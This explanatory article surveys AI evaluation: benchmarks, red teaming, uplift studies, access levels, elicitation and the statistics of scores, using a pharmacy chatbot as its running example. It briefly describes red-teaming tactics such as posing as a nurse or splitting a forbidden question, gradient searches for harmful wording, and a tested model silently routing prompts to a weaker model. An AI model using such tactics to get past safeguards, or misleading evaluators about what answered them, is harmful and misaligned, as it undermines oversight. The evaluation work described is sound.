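# How to evaluate AI systems, and how much access evaluators need

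## What is an AI evaluation, and what can an evaluator be given access to?

An AI evaluation is a systematic attempt to measure what an AI system can do, how it behaves or what effects it has. Developers evaluate a model while building it and again before releasing it. Companies evaluate models to decide which one to buy, and governments evaluate them to find out whether they could help somebody break into a computer network or make a chemical weapon. The European Union, New York and California have written evaluations of advanced models into law. How much an evaluation reveals depends on the method and on how much of the system the evaluator is allowed to examine.

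One example can introduce most of the vocabulary. Suppose a pharmacy chain pays to use a language model (the kind of text-producing AI system behind ChatGPT) for a website chatbot that answers customers' questions about medicines.

### The main methods

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. For the pharmacy, it could be a thousand questions about which drugs are dangerous together, with answers checked by a pharmacist. The tester gives the chatbot every question and reports the percentage it got right. Because the questions and the rule stay the same, a rival chatbot can take the same test next week. A computer can mark multiple-choice answers by simple matching. For longer answers, testers often use another language model as the marker. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), a guide from a group of government testing bodies called the International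 Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, counts this as part of automated evaluation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its draft guide *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), suggests that automated benchmarks may suit organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but warns that they cannot meet every aim an evaluator might have.

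Red teaming means trying to make a system fail. The tester adapts each question to the system's earlier answers rather than following a fixed list. A red-teamer testing the pharmacy chatbot might pose as a nurse to get a dangerous dose from it, or split one forbidden question into six that look harmless. The result is usually a collection of failures, each with the input that caused it. Two red teams testing the same chatbot may find quite different failures.

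An uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system. The pharmacy could randomly give half of 200 customers the chatbot and the other half the leaflet in the box and a search engine, then ask everyone to work out whether three particular medicines are safe together. If 70% of the chatbot group and 60% of the others get it right, the uplift is ten percentage points. Uplift can differ greatly from a benchmark score. A chatbot that answers 95% of the benchmark questions correctly may produce no uplift if customers forget to mention that they take blood thinners. Researchers use the same design for dangerous tasks, where they worry that uplift will be large. NIST published a draft guide to such studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, in November 2026 and is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

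Field monitoring tracks a system after release through conversation logs, complaints and incident reports. For example, the supplier might update the model in March, and by April the pharmacy might find in its records that the chatbot is recommending a cough syrup that has been withdrawn from sale. Testers may have missed this because none of them thought to ask about the syrup. Monitoring catches problems that real users run into, but by then somebody may already have taken the syrup.

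An audit is an assessment by someone other than the developer that checks a system, or the developer's claims about it, against stated criteria. An auditor may use any of the methods above. If the pharmacy advertises that its chatbot never advises anyone to exceed the maximum dose, the auditor can test that claim. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, use New York City's Local Law 144 as their case study. The law requires employers in the city who use automated tools for hiring decisions to have an independent auditor test whether the tool disadvantages particular groups. The audit must take place before the tool is first used and every year after that, with a public summary, and penalties run up to $1,500 per instance. Cen and Alur use the word "audit" more broadly than many writers do, and include a company's checks on itself. They also distinguish retrospective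 audits, which examine what a system has already done, from prospective ones, which take place before release or test the system on hypothetical cases.

### Who does the evaluating

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) found that developers did most of the evaluation of proprietary and unreleased systems in-house and chose which methods and results to disclose. A developer's own staff can usually see far more of the system than any outsider can, but they have a conflict of interest because they work for the company that wants to sell it.

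A developer can also hire a contractor. Cen and Alur call such a firm an external auditor and note that its contract typically fixes the scope of the job. They keep the term "third-party auditor" for people the developer has not hired: academic researchers, journalists, non-profit groups and government agencies. Many documents call any outsider a third party, paid or not, so it helps to check who chose the evaluator and who is paying. Independent researchers can choose their own questions but generally have only the access the public has, unless the developer agrees to more. A government body may have the legal power to require access, or it may also depend on the developer's agreement.

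The pharmacy also belongs on the list. It is a deployer, an organisation that uses somebody else's model, and NIST's benchmark guide addresses deployers as well as developers and third-party evaluators. The pharmacy knows its customers and products but may know very little about the model.

### What there is to look at

The core of a language model is a set of numbers, often many billions, called weights. Training sets their values, which are stored in a file. Anyone with that file and suitable computers can run, copy or alter the model, which is why companies guard it.

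When a customer types a question, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into numbers. The model combines those numbers with its weights in a long series of steps, and the intermediate results are called activations. Because the weights stay the same from one question to the next while the activations differ for every input, evaluators can look at the activations to study what the model is computing about a particular question.

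The series ends with a probability for every token that could come next. After "Take this tablet with a glass of", the model might give "water" a probability of 0.93 and "milk" 0.04. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next one. The customer sees only the tokens picked. An evaluator who can see the probabilities can tell whether a token was almost certain to be picked or about as likely as another, and can multiply the probabilities along a sentence to get the probability of the whole sentence. A dangerous answer that comes up once in a million conversations will almost certainly not appear in a test of a thousand, but an evaluator who already knows its wording can still calculate its probability this way.

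A gradient is the rate at which one quantity changes as another changes by a tiny amount. If *p* is the probability that the chatbot gives a particular harmful answer and *w* is one of its weights, the gradient for that weight is ∂*p*/∂*w*. Training uses such gradients to decide which way to adjust each weight. An evaluator can instead calculate gradients for the input, to work out which changes to the wording would raise *p* fastest. Without gradients, the evaluator has to find that wording by trial and error.

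Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, and it changes the model's weights. Developers fine-tune a model to make it more useful or better behaved. Evaluators do it to test for abilities that the model's refusals may hide. For example, if a model refuses to explain how to make a poison, a little fine-tuning can show whether it already had the ability to do so. This is one form of elicitation, in which an evaluator uses prompting, tools or further training to get the best performance a model is capable of.

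The pharmacy's customers use a system built around the model. It normally includes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation ("You are a helpful pharmacy assistant; do not discuss competitors"). It may also include filters, which are separate programs that block certain questions or answers, and tools, such as a search of the stock database. If the chatbot declines a question about opioids, the refusal could come from the model's training, the system prompt, or a filter that reacted to one word, and a customer can't tell which. Casper and colleagues count this among the drawbacks of testing from outside, since the tester cannot examine the filters separately from the rest of the system. Because the prompt, filters and tools can differ, two evaluators who report on "the same model" may also have tested different systems.

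### Four kinds of access

The terms black-box, grey-box and white-box come from software testing. Casper and colleagues applied them to AI audits and added the term "outside-the-box" for access to information about the system's development and use.

| Access | What the evaluator sees | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The outputs that come back for chosen inputs, and nothing else | Run benchmarks and uplift studies; red-team by hand or by automated trial and error |
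| Grey-box | Outputs, plus some internal quantities such as token probabilities or selected activations | All of the above; use those quantities to guide the search for failures |
| White-box | The whole model, including weights, activations and gradients | All of the above; search for failures with gradients, study the model's internal mechanisms, fine-tune it |
| Outside-the-box | What surrounds the model: training data, code, documentation, deployment details, the developer's own test results | Trace a fault to the data or to a design decision; check the developer's methods; aim other tests better |

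Black-box access means being able to send queries to a system and see only its outputs. Most people already have this, and Cen and Alur compare it to ordinary use of Google Search or ChatGPT. A developer might give evaluators more than the public gets, by turning off the filters or lifting the limit on the number of queries, but the access is still black-box as long as they see only outputs. Cen and Alur want every audit to have at least black-box access, while Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more.

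Grey-box access is a loose category that ranges from seeing the token probabilities for each answer to reading the model's internal activations. Near the most permissive end is what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, in which an evaluator can run any analysis on the model indirectly but cannot copy its weights. They label this a very light grey, yet in their comparison it permits every white-box technique they list except copying the weights. It is a form of structured access, the general term for arrangements that let evaluators run defined analyses on a model without holding a copy of it.

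The first three rows of the table are levels of access, and each level includes the ones below it. Outside-the-box access is separate from these levels. A researcher can have all of a model's weights without knowing what text its developer trained it on, and an auditor can have extensive training records without being able to query the model. Outside-the-box information ranges from a model card (the short summary that many developers publish with a model) to the complete records of training and testing.

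### Openness to the public and access for an evaluator

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, whether or not its training data are public. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. Anyone with enough computing power can get white-box access to such a model without asking permission. The weights alone do not give an evaluator outside-the-box access, such as access to the training data or the developer's test records.

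The company behind a closed model keeps the weights on computers it controls and lets customers send queries. It can also give separate access to an evaluator it chooses. In May 2026, NIST's testing centre announced agreements with Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind to test their models before release, following deals with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, according to the Miami Herald's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight*. Such agreements don't give the public access, and they can give the evaluator anything from early queries to access to the model's internals. Calling a model "closed" therefore doesn't specify how much access an auditor had.

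### NIST and the term "super intelligence"

NIST is a measurement and standards agency within the US Department of Commerce, not a regulator. Its *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the duties of its centre for testing advanced AI, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, helping with voluntary standards, and running unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security. The centre began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced in June 2025 that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described a shift towards the potential of commercial systems, with safety testing to continue.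 The centre has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. All three names still appear in NIST's list of news items, and "AISI" in an older document may mean either the American institute or its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute.

The latest change followed an executive order of 29 September 2026, in which President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in websites, reports and policy documents, but not in statutory texts. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order defines SI by pointing to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set. The pharmacy's chatbot is therefore SI in a federal document, and "SI-driven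 uplift" in the title of NIST's draft means the ordinary AI uplift described above. Elsewhere, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Giella found that agencies have mostly complied with the order, though some of their pages use both terms.

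## Why do researchers disagree about how to evaluate AI systems?

Two evaluators can agree on all of these terms and still design different tests for the pharmacy's chatbot. One might look for the hardest question the chatbot can answer, while the other looks for the easiest question it gets wrong. Researchers also disagree about what a score measures, how hard to push a model before recording its result, whether a test needs human participants, and which older science to learn from. Most of these disputes appear in a list of open questions from staff at NIST's testing centre. Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, sort the questions into three groups: whether a measurement is valid, how to interpret the result, and how to measure AI systems in real use.

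### Accuracy on maths problems, or mathematical reasoning?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its authors say it measures. When a developer announces that its new model is better at mathematical reasoning, the evidence is often that the model got more maths problems right. Keller and colleagues use this as an example of a claim that doesn't match the measurement behind it. A student can get a problem right by working it out, by recognising a familiar type, or by remembering the answer from last year's paper, and the mark is the same each time.

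*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) splits a benchmark into the phenomenon it is meant to measure, the task and the metric. In GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give a short answer to each problem, and the metric is whether that answer exactly matches the official one. Either the task or the metric can be a poor stand-in for the phenomenon. The paper also discusses AIME, an exam that students sit without calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

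To find out how common such problems are, Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six research conferences, the latest from 2024. They narrowed these to 2,189 using keywords, then to 522 using a language model. A team of 29 experts read those and kept 445 that introduced a benchmark. Almost all had a weakness. About 78% defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 53% offered evidence of construct validity. The reviews also required judgement. When two experts coded the same papers, their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general picture.

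In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether benchmark scores reflect the concepts the benchmarks are supposed to measure. If they do, two bias benchmarks should rank models similarly, and their rankings should match those of a reasoning benchmark less closely. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 benchmarks for the main analysis. Benchmarks for refusal, bias and safety detection often agreed poorly with others of the same label, and some correlations were negative. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as benchmarks within each group agreed with one another, so the scores provide little evidence that reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format (such as multiple choice) predicted agreement about twice as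 strongly as a shared concept.

Their clearest example is BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. In one item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy are closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model.

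A buyer might argue that it matters little what reasoning and knowledge benchmarks measure if they rank models in nearly the same order, because either will pick out the stronger model. The July 2026 guide from NAAIMES, the international network of government testing bodies, leaves room for this view by saying that a benchmark can be worth using because it predicts an outcome of interest, even if it doesn't measure that outcome directly. The argument is weaker for safety, where benchmarks with the same label can rank models differently. Desai and colleagues don't conclude from this that the benchmarks are badly made. Safety may have several parts, much as the Apgar score, which doctors find useful for assessing newborn babies, adds up five signs that need not go together.

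### The best performance or the reliable one

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) argue in *Humanity's First Exam* that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into 136 families of four close variants and tested each model on every question six times.

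Their strict score is the probability that a model answers all four variants correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in all. The model tries each variant six times. If it gets *c* of those tries right, the chance that four tries drawn from the six are all right is C(*c*,4)/C(6,4), where C(*n*,4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. With five right, that is 5/15, or one third. The score for a family is the product of the chances for its four variants, so a single wrong answer in 24 cuts it from 1 to one third.

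The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try but averaged 86% on the strict score. The gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and the higher-scoring GPT-6.2 Astra grew from 6.6 percentage points on a single try to 29.4 on the strict score. The strict score is more relevant for a pharmacy whose chatbot will be asked the same question about paracetamol thousands of times, in slightly different words.

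This result isn't an estimate of how often models fail in daily life, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. We also don't know how people would do on the same test, because nobody gave them the variants or asked them to repeat it. Individual people got 91% of the original questions right, and only 86 of the 136 questions got correct answers from all four people who tried them. Some of the gap comes from questions that models consistently get wrong, rather than from inconsistency between tries. GPT-6.2 Astra did almost as well with one try (97.8%) as with the best of four (97.9%), so it failed the same few questions nearly every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. Misread pictures accounted for 73% of wrong answers.

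For dangerous abilities, however, a system's best attempt matters more than its average. Someone trying to break into a computer network can fail 900 times and needs to succeed only once, so reporting average performance may make a system seem safer than it is. Each side is right about its own question, but a single headline score isn't enough to answer both. Keller and colleagues list as unsettled which methods can separate best-case or worst-case performance from average reliability.

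### How hard to push the model

An evaluator who wants the best case has to decide how much effort to put into elicitation. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compare a typical test to examining a human expert under severe time pressure. These researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more tokens than usual to work with. The models could also submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, and one correct answer was enough. The average gains, in percentage points (benchmark points for HealthBench), varied a great deal:

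| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (tasks at a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
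| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The software benchmarks had less room to gain because their usual budgets were already large, but HealthBench scores barely changed even though its usual budget was tiny. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems, so it amounts to between one and two extra problems per model. Still, newer models generally made better use of large budgets, and McFadyen and colleagues warn that a fixed small budget may increasingly understate ability as models improve. They want evaluators to report a curve of performance against computing effort instead of one number.

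One could object that McFadyen and colleagues' method is too generous, because in half of the attempts the software gave the model feedback on whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, where an attacker finds out whether a break-in has worked, but a patient with a medical question usually can't check the answer. When they counted only the first or last answer in the attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

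Elicitation can also go wrong through overfitting. If an evaluator tries a hundred prompts on the same questions and publishes the best score, that score partly reflects luck. NAAIMES therefore advises evaluators to adjust their prompts on one set of questions and take the final score from another set they haven't looked at. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five questions for early experiments, then splitting the rest into 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test.

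Comparing models is also difficult because a prompt given to all of them may happen to suit one, while writing a separate prompt for each makes the results depend partly on the evaluator's skill and patience. NAAIMES requires evaluators to mark every model's answers the same way but lets the choice of prompts depend on the purpose of the test.

### Why two competent teams get different scores

In October 2024 Anthropic reported that its new Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The research organisation Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55%. Epoch AI attributed the difference to settings but couldn't identify which ones, because people who run benchmarks often don't publish their prompt or temperature setting (how much randomness is used in choosing each token).

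On question-and-answer tests like GPQA, the way the test is run now seems to have a fairly small effect on scores. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on the open-weight model gpt-oss, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could produce on so few questions. In a separate check of top models, Epoch AI found no significant difference between its GPQA scores and the developers' own.

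Disagreement is greater when the model acts as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps with tools. An agent needs a scaffold, the software that passes the model information, gives it tools and turns its outputs into actions. Switching only the scaffold changed GPT-5's score on a software benchmark by up to 11 percentage points, according to The Decoder's report on Epoch AI's research. Some models are much less sensitive. *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a 2026 paper on the coding benchmark of the same name, compares three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The scores of the model GLM-5.3 varied by less than one point, and those of the model Inkling by 7.5.

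Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, asked whether a longer test would fix this. They analysed 22 agent benchmarks with a method from educational testing that splits the variation in scores into its sources. Let *V*(M) be the variation that comes from lasting differences between models, and *V*(MS) the variation that arises because some models suit some scaffolds better than others. With unlimited tasks and *n* scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models can rise no higher than

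*V*(M) / (*V*(M) + *V*(MS)/*n*).

If the two kinds of variation are equal and the evaluator uses two scaffolds, reliability cannot exceed 1/(1 + ½), or 0.67, however long the test is. In the paper's data, adding any number of similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10. Reliability was at least 0.94 out of 1 for rankings of particular model-and-scaffold pairs, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for rankings of the models themselves. A company choosing between two finished products can therefore trust such a ranking more than a researcher can when comparing the underlying models. Most of the nine benchmarks in the main dataset had only two scaffolds, so the estimates for any single benchmark are rough.

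The marker can also make scores vary. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, a 2026 audit of tests for tool-using models, includes 23 runs of LiveMCPBench with an identical set-up. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Some of this variation came from the model being tested, and some came from the language model that marks the results, which writes new criteria for each task on every run.

Evaluation results can also depend on which company hosts the model. NAAIMES warns that a host can run a model with a shorter memory or less precise weights, either of which can change its abilities. When outside testers evaluated Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, it refused some of their prompts and passed others to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. On one benchmark, the rate of these fallbacks was 100%.

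### Benchmarks or studies with people

Benchmarks are cheap to repeat, but critics object that they leave out the user. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) write that benchmarks alone predict real-world effects poorly, and that red teaming usually lacks the controls needed to show cause and effect. They see uplift studies as a way to address these limitations.

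Each customer in the pharmacy's study has two possible results, *Y*(1), how well they would do with the chatbot, and *Y*(0), how well they would do without it. The uplift for that customer is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0). Nobody can observe both results, since each customer is either in the chatbot group or not. But random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in health knowledge, eyesight, patience and everything else, so the difference between their average scores is an estimate of the average uplift. This assumes that everyone in the chatbot group gets the same chatbot and that nobody in the other group benefits from it.

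Both assumptions may not hold with AI. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running one, and identified nine problems. The only one they consider specific to language models is that the model may change during the study. One interviewee working on a cybersecurity study found that a public model had started refusing to run code, which it used to do, and that the earlier version was no longer available. The other assumption fails when participants share tips or the control group uses AI despite the rules. Another interviewee pointed out that the control group in a drug trial can't easily get the drug, but anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot.

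It is also hard to decide which tools the control group should have. Programmers had autocomplete before they had AI assistants, so a study of an assistant measures its advantage over whatever tools the control group may use. Participants know whether they have the AI, and their expectations may affect how they perform. Results also depend on how skilled participants are with the AI, since a beginner might gain nothing at first but a great deal after six months of practice.

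Other problems limit how widely a study's results apply. Real attackers don't volunteer for studies, so researchers recruit students or professionals instead. A study of misuse has to pick one route to the harm, and finding no uplift on that route doesn't rule out uplift on others. Published reports often omit basic facts, such as whether participants had a day or a week to complete the task. By the time a study is finished, people may have become better at using AI and developers may have released stronger models. Testing a new model means recruiting a new group of participants.

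Paskov and colleagues also collected remedies. Developers could keep a fixed version of the model available until the study ends. Researchers could lend the control group laptops that block AI sites. They could also offer an amnesty afterwards to people who admit to cheating, and exclude their results. But tighter control makes a study less like ordinary life, where people use AI for months and talk to one another about it.

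The interviews took place in July and August 2025 with 16 experts, 14 of whom worked at American institutions and only one of whom worked at an AI company. Their answers show what goes wrong in these studies but not how often. The studies are also limited by their size, with a median of 110 participants. If the pharmacy's study were that small, an uplift of ten points could easily be due to chance.

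A benchmark is the practical choice for a first look at many models. But a claim that a model would help an amateur make a weapon is about people, so at some point somebody has to test it on people. Keller and colleagues also treat this as an open question, asking what reproducible experiments could show whether AI improves people's ability to do physical tasks such as laboratory biology.

### Which science to borrow from

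Psychologists have spent decades trying to measure things that nobody can see, such as personality. Desai and colleagues adapted their method from a 1959 paper by two of them, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske. One of those colleagues, Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research, had already argued for bringing social-science measurement into AI evaluation, and Bean and colleagues take the same approach. One difficulty, Desai and colleagues write, is that psychologists normally check a new test against an established one, but few if any AI benchmarks have been through that process. Another is that a single general ability may raise a model's scores on everything, which makes it hard to tell whether two benchmarks measure different things.

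NIST's staff look to metrology, the science of measurement. A metrologist states exactly what quantity an instrument measures and attaches an uncertainty to every result. Keller and colleagues complain that many AI evaluations do neither. Doing both would improve almost any test, but it wouldn't settle disagreements about definitions, and two research groups may mean different things by "harmless". Keller and colleagues list as open questions what concepts current evaluations measure and how well tests before release predict what happens afterwards. They also ask when AI systems should evaluate other AI systems, and when a model's activations give a more reliable measurement than its outputs alone.

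Safety engineers start from an accident and work backwards to its causes. The closest equivalent in AI evaluation is a risk model, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes as a theory of how what an evaluator measures could lead to real-world harm. Some third-party evaluators use risk models because they tie a test to a concrete scenario instead of an abstract ability. One objection is that many evaluations, including ordinary public benchmarks, aren't about risk. Another is that a test built around a risk model depends on the quality of its scenario. Paskov and colleagues note that the threat models behind misuse studies are often vague, and their interviewee's warning about untested routes to harm applies here too.

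The three approaches are mostly compatible, though they compete for researchers' attention. An evaluator could use a risk model to decide that a test should cover poisons, social-science methods to check that the test measures knowledge of poisons rather than skill at multiple choice, and metrology to report how uncertain the score is.

### What government testers agreed in February 2026

Government testers have settled some of this. In December 2025 NIST's centre hosted a meeting in San Diego between industry representatives and the members of NAAIMES, an international network for AI measurement and evaluation. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. On 13 February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement and five open questions. The agreed practices are for automated evaluations,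 according to the full title of NIST's announcement, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

They agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before building or running it, and use that purpose to choose between testing best-case performance and expected use. Even on a small budget, evaluators should check the quality of their work, for example by reading transcripts of what the model did. They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, describe each evaluation separately along with the elicitation it involved, and put the main findings in terms non-specialists can follow. To strengthen validity, they should report uncertainty and make test conditions realistic. They should also consider different languages and cultures, since a safeguard that works in one place may fail in another.

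The members left open whether evaluations should use risk models, what to test first when money, people and time are short, and how much to publish when the details could help somebody reproduce a dangerous ability. They also didn't agree on how flexible a standard report template should be, or on how to test a whole AI system, with its filters and tools, rather than the model alone.

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises answers that three national institutes have since offered. Singapore's institute gives advice on testing whole systems, including on realistic test environments and representative data. Canada's argues for as much openness as possible, except about details such as dangerous chemical or biological information and methods for getting past safeguards. France's recommends that evaluators first ask which decision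 a test will inform and what result would change it, then start with light tests and run deeper ones only if the light tests find something. The summary includes no answer on risk models or report templates.

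## How much does a test score prove?

Government testers agreed that evaluators should report the uncertainty in their scores. For example, suppose the pharmacy tests a chatbot on 500 questions about medicines and it answers 400 correctly, a score of 80%. Another 500 questions, chosen just as carefully, would probably have given a slightly different score. Asking the same 500 questions again might also change the score, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time.

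### The margin of error on one score

The usual calculation treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool, as a pollster treats 500 voters. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the formulas for language models. If a model gets a fraction *p* of *n* questions right, the standard error (roughly, how far a score typically lies from the one the whole pool would give) is

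√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.8 × 0.2/500) ≈ 0.018,

or 1.8 percentage points. About 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the pool's, so the 95% interval extends 3.5 points either way, from 76.5% to 83.5%. Because *n* is under a square root, halving the interval takes four times as many questions.

The formula is unreliable for small tests. If a chatbot gets 10 out of 10, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that its true score is certain to be perfect. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), whose title refers to the central limit theorem behind the formula, found that on small datasets, confidence intervals from the formula contain the true score less often than they should. The paper advises against using the formula for fewer than a few hundred questions. Larger benchmarks have the same problem when evaluators split the scores by topic.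 One mathematics benchmark has about 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

Even a correct interval covers only chance. A test with poor construct validity can have a very narrow one.

### This test, or all questions like it

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), NIST's report AI 800-3, separates two things that a score of 80% could mean. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on the questions in the benchmark. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all similar questions. The best estimate of both may be 80%, but the uncertainties differ.

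A score depends partly on chance, both in which questions the testers chose and in which answers the model gave. Benchmark accuracy involves only chance in the answers, since the questions are fixed, while generalised accuracy involves both.

If the chatbot always gets 300 of the questions right and has a 50% chance on each of the other 200, it scores 400 on average. Randomness in its answers then gives a standard error of 1.4 points, and chance in which questions were chosen gives another 1.1. Variances (squared standard errors) add up, so the total is √(1.4² + 1.1²), the same 1.8 points as before. If the pharmacy asks every question ten times and averages the results, the first error falls to about 0.4 points, but the second stays at 1.1 unless the pharmacy adds new questions.

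The ordinary formula therefore suits generalised accuracy but gives too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy, as NIST's online summary, *New Report*, explains. The difference between two models can also be statistically significant on the fixed test but not on the wider pool. The pharmacy needs benchmark accuracy if its questions cover every dangerous combination of the products it sells, and generalised accuracy if they are only examples of what customers might ask.

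The second case is more common, but the questions are often not drawn at random from any wider pool. In the survey by Bean and colleagues, only 7.0% of benchmarks relied entirely on random sampling to choose their questions, and 12.3% took them only from datasets that were easy to get. If the testers happened to pick easy questions, the whole interval will be too high, and the formula will not show it.

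Some evaluators try to remove randomness from the answers by lowering the temperature, so that the model always gives its most likely answer. Miller advises against this. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The variance per question is 1/4, of which 1/6 comes from randomness in the answers and 1/12 from differences between the questions. At zero temperature, the full 1/4 comes from differences between the questions, so the total is no smaller. If the model answers without first writing out its reasoning, an evaluator with grey-box access can do better by using the probability of the correct token as the score for each question, which cuts the total to 1/12.

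### Questions that come in groups

Now suppose the 500 questions come in groups of five, with each group about one medicine's leaflet. A chatbot that misreads a leaflet may get all five questions wrong, so five answers about one leaflet tell the pharmacy less than five answers about different ones. If the correlation within groups is 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2.

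The standard error grows by a factor of the square root of that, to about 2.7 points, and the interval widens from 3.5 points either way to about 5.2. The test is only as precise as one with 227 unrelated questions.

The effect can be larger on real benchmarks. Miller calculated the standard error both ways for Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. It was 0.44 points when he ignored which questions shared a passage and 1.34 when he took this into account. On RACE-H, another reading test, the difference was only 10%.

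### What a mixed model adds

These formulas treat all questions as equally informative. NIST's report shows how evaluators can instead use a generalised linear mixed model, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model together. In a simple version, the chance *p* that a model with ability *a* correctly answers a question of difficulty *d* follows

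log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*.

The left-hand side, called the log-odds, converts a probability between 0 and 1 into a number of any size, so subtracting difficulty from ability never gives an impossible probability. The word "generalised" refers to this conversion. A model with an ability of 1.4 has an 80% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty (*d* = 0). Its chance is 50% when *d* is 1.4 and 94% when *d* is −1.4.

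The method is "mixed" because it estimates each AI model's ability as a separate fixed number but treats the question difficulties as random draws from a bell curve, whose width it estimates from the data. The bell curve makes extreme difficulties unlikely, which limits the influence of a few odd results. For example, if every model fails a question, the raw results would fit an infinite difficulty, but the bell curve keeps the estimate high but finite. Statisticians call this partial pooling, because the estimate for each question also depends on data from the other questions.

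To handle groups, an evaluator can add a term for each leaflet, language or scaffold, again with its own bell curve. The last step is to convert the result back into a percentage. This requires averaging the model's chances over the whole curve of difficulties, not just taking its chance on an average question. For example, the three chances above, 94%, 80% and 50%, average 75%.

Partial pooling is most useful when data are scarce. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe a version developed at the UK's AI Security Institute for evaluations with fewer than 20 results each. They point out that a single agent task can use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens.

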